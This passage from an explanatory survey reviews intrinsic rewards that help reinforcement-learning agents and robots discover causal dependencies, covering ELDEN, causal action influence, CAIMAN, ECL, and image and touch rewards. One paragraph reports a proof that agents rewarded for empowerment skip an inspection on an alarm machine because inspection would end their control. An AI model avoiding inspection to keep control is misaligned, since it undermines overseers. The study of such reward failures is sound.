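In the kitchen, ELDEN failed unless its models trained more often on transitions they had predicted badly, which included rare events such as frying the meatball in butter. Prediction error was therefore still useful for choosing training data, even though it did not reward the agent. The agents also had hard-coded skills for moving to objects, grasping, dropping and operating switches, so they did not have to discover these interactions one motor command at a time.

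### Rewarding the agent's own influence

*Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, by Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), proposes a reward for being able to affect an object. Its measure, causal action influence, is

Cⱼ(s) = average over actions of D( p(s′ⱼ | s, a) ‖ p(s′ⱼ | s) ),

where s′ⱼ is the object's next state. The first distribution depends on the action and the second averages over all available actions. If the action makes no difference, the two are the same and the influence is zero.

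If one in four available actions would push an object a known distance and the others would leave it in place, the influence is about 0.81 bits. If the object instead moves at random regardless of the action, the influence is zero, so the agent gets no reward for watching a random television it cannot control. Because the measure depends on which actions are available rather than which one the agent takes, an arm next to an object gets a reward even if it then moves away.

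Seitzer and colleagues estimated the averages by sampling 64 actions. In a simulated pick-and-place environment, their measure achieved an F1 score of 0.89 at identifying when an arm could influence an object. A simple record of contacts scored 0.73, partly because an arm can be close enough to move an object without touching it yet.

With no task reward, the arm learned to grasp an object, lift it and hold it in the air after 2,000 episodes. Adding influence as a bonus to a task reward helped the arm reach a 60% success rate four times as fast. These are good results for learning to manipulate an object, but holding an object keeps the influence high, so the influence reward provides no incentive to put it down.

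On the table with three cubes, this reward would probably favour the red cube, which the curious arm already preferred. The arm can move the red cube but not the other two, so its influence on their positions is always zero. The model mainly missed dependencies in the other direction, where the fixed and drifting cubes affect the arm. A reward for influencing the gripper's own position could even discourage collisions, because an obstacle limits where the gripper can go.

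Only eight of the 135 true edges on that table start at the action. Playing with the red cube would also reveal how it interacts with the gripper, but finding the edges from the other two cubes would still depend on chance. Seitzer and colleagues name influence between objects as a direction for future work.

Viteri and colleagues prove that rewarding empowerment, a measure of the agent's control, also fails on their alarm machine. The agent controls the digit on the display by choosing between two buttons, which gives it one bit of empowerment whenever the display is due to change. Inspection would end that control, so the policies that earn the most empowerment skip it, whatever the discount factor.

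### From simulation to a robot dog

A lasting reward for influence is more useful when the agent has one object to move and a task to complete. *CAIMAN* (Yuan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used causal action influence to teach a four-legged robot to push a box to a target, sometimes around walls. The robot received a reward for success and another for influence over the box. A pretrained policy handled walking, so the new policy only had to choose the robot's direction and speed.

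With the influence reward, the robot did poorly when it had to learn the box's dynamics from scratch, probably because this took too much data. Yuan and colleagues therefore supplied a simple rule that the box moves in the same direction as the robot if the robot is near the box and moving towards it. A neural network learned to correct this rule for friction, collisions with walls and other effects.

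In the tasks with walls, only the combination of the rule and the learned model produced notable success. The rule made the reward useful before the robot had much experience of pushing. PredDiff might benefit from similar help, such as a rough rule that solid objects stop a gripper, but the rule would need to be in the full predictor, not the causal one.

The only other method with notable success with walls was random network distillation restricted to the box's state, though its final success rate was lower. Applied to the full state, random network distillation produced no useful pushing. Yuan and colleagues attribute their reward's advantage partly to avoiding detachment, since it does not get used up as novelty rewards do. That persistence could become a disadvantage when there are several objects to learn about.

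Yuan and colleagues then transferred the policies to a real Unitree Go2, which pushed a 5.5 kg box without further training. An external motion-capture system tracked the robot, the box and the obstacles. All the exploration had taken place in simulation.

### Combining a causal graph with empowerment and curiosity

*Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* describes ECL, a method that combines these ideas in three stages. ECL first uses PredDiff to collect data and learn a causal graph. It then looks for actions that give more empowerment under the causal model than under the full model, and uses the new data to revise the graph. Finally, it learns a task with an added curiosity reward.

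In practice, the second stage simplifies the difference in empowerment to the divergence between the two models' predictions. The agent seeks actions for which using the graph changes the prediction, whether or not those actions give it much control. The predictive model stays fixed during this stage, so if it hasn't already learned what a collision does, it can't learn that from new collisions.

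The curiosity reward in the third stage is the average log ratio in PredDiff, without the scaling and tanh, so it does not reward pure randomness, but it depends on what the full model has already learned. The paper reports that this reward worked better than a differently named alternative but gives the same formula for both, so it is unclear what the comparison tested.

ECL improved some graphs. In a simulation where changing one object's colour can change the colours of others, it found 97% of the true edges in the most complex graph, compared with 92% for Wang and colleagues' 2022 method. On the robot arm's table, it found more dependencies involving the gripper, the movable cube and the action. That fits a method that favours control, but it's less clear that ECL helped with the fixed cube, which mattered most for the curious arm.

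### Learning from images and touch

Most of these methods receive each object's position and other properties as separate variables, which a camera image does not provide. Wang and colleagues' test also assumes that the variables' next values are independent of one another, given the current state and action. Neighbouring pixels generally don't satisfy this, because many of them change together when an object moves.

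Redundant variables cause another problem. If a robot's state includes both its joint angles and the hand position they determine, either can make the other unnecessary for a prediction. In a test that removes one variable at a time, neither might then appear to matter.

In *From Kicking to Causality*, Xu and Triesch (2025) measured influence from images in a simulated crib. An invisible rope tied one of a virtual infant's limbs to a mobile overhead, and the infant had to discover which limb moved it. A neural network, trained beforehand on images from the same environment, reduced each camera image to 64 numbers.

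For each action, Xu and Triesch compared the distribution of images that usually followed it with the distribution that followed the infant's behaviour in general. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For a single number, it is

W = ∫₀¹ |q₁(u) − q₂(u)| du,

where q₁(u) and q₂(u) are the values below which a fraction u of each distribution lies. If a kick shifts every outcome by 0.5, the distance is 0.5, however widely the outcomes vary. Random movement does not raise this reward by itself, although it makes the two distributions harder to estimate.

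When only the infant moved the mobile, rewards for visible movement worked too. But when Xu and Triesch shook the mobile with strong random forces, those rewards were high whatever the infant did, and the infant failed to learn. With the influence reward, it still learned to move the limb connected to the mobile. The experiment had only one object, and the reward stayed high after the infant had found the connection, so this does not show that an agent with this reward would move on to other objects.

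ECL also learned to control simulated systems from images, including some with distracting video backgrounds. It used an existing image encoder to extract the variables. The tests measured task rewards and showed the resulting behaviour, but did not show how many dependencies the agent had identified correctly.

Touch gives a robot a more direct sign of interaction. *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction* (2026) gives extra weight to uncertainty about touch in an exploration reward. In simulation, this drew robots towards contact, and they learned to grasp and manipulate objects without task rewards or demonstrations during exploration. If a gripper has neglected a fixed cube, a touch signal could make the first collision stand out even though the cube doesn't move.

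*ContactExplorer* (2026) instead rewards robot hands for new combinations of fingers and object regions in contact. The paper argues that contact forces change too abruptly to predict reliably, and that rewarding new distances between hand and object may not lead to contact. Its reward should shrink once the hand has tried the available combinations. But a new contact pattern need not reveal a new dependency, so a hand could spend a long time touching different parts of one object.

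### What the agent may leave unlearned

| Reward | First contact with a new object | After the model has learned the dependency | What the designers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| PredDiff | About zero | About zero | Object positions and skills |
| Annabi's belief rewards | Can attract the agent in advance | Little reason to repeat the test | Separate variables and earlier knowledge of movement |
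| ELDEN | Zero if all models agree that nothing will happen | About zero | Object states and skills |
| Causal action influence | Low until the model has learned how actions affect the object | Stays high while the agent can affect the object | Object states and a choice of which objects count |
| Xu and Triesch's image reward | Low until the model has learned the action's effect | Stays high | A trained image encoder |

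The entries on first contact and later rewards mostly follow from how each method works. They suggest that rewards that disappear once the agent knows a dependency encourage it to move on, but may also end before it has learned the details.

For example, an agent can know that a cube blocks the gripper without knowing exactly where the gripper will stop. Once the edge is in the graph, PredDiff gives no reward if the full and causal predictors are equally inaccurate. The agent could therefore collect enough data to learn a correct graph but too little to plan a careful movement around the cube.

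Wang, Hu and colleagues chose this bias for ELDEN deliberately. They expected the method to struggle with tasks that need precise control, such as turning the meatball to a particular angle. They tested a simpler case, in which an agent had to reach one location in an empty room with no interactions between objects to discover. The prediction-error agent learned fastest, followed by ELDEN and then an agent without an intrinsic reward, though all three eventually succeeded.

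"ELDEN: Exploration via Local Dependencies" suggests combining its method with a curiosity reward for learning how objects move. This could fill in the missing detail, but if the added reward were raw prediction error, it would also reward the agent for continuing to roll the meatball. The outcome would then depend on the weight of each reward or the order in which the agent uses them.
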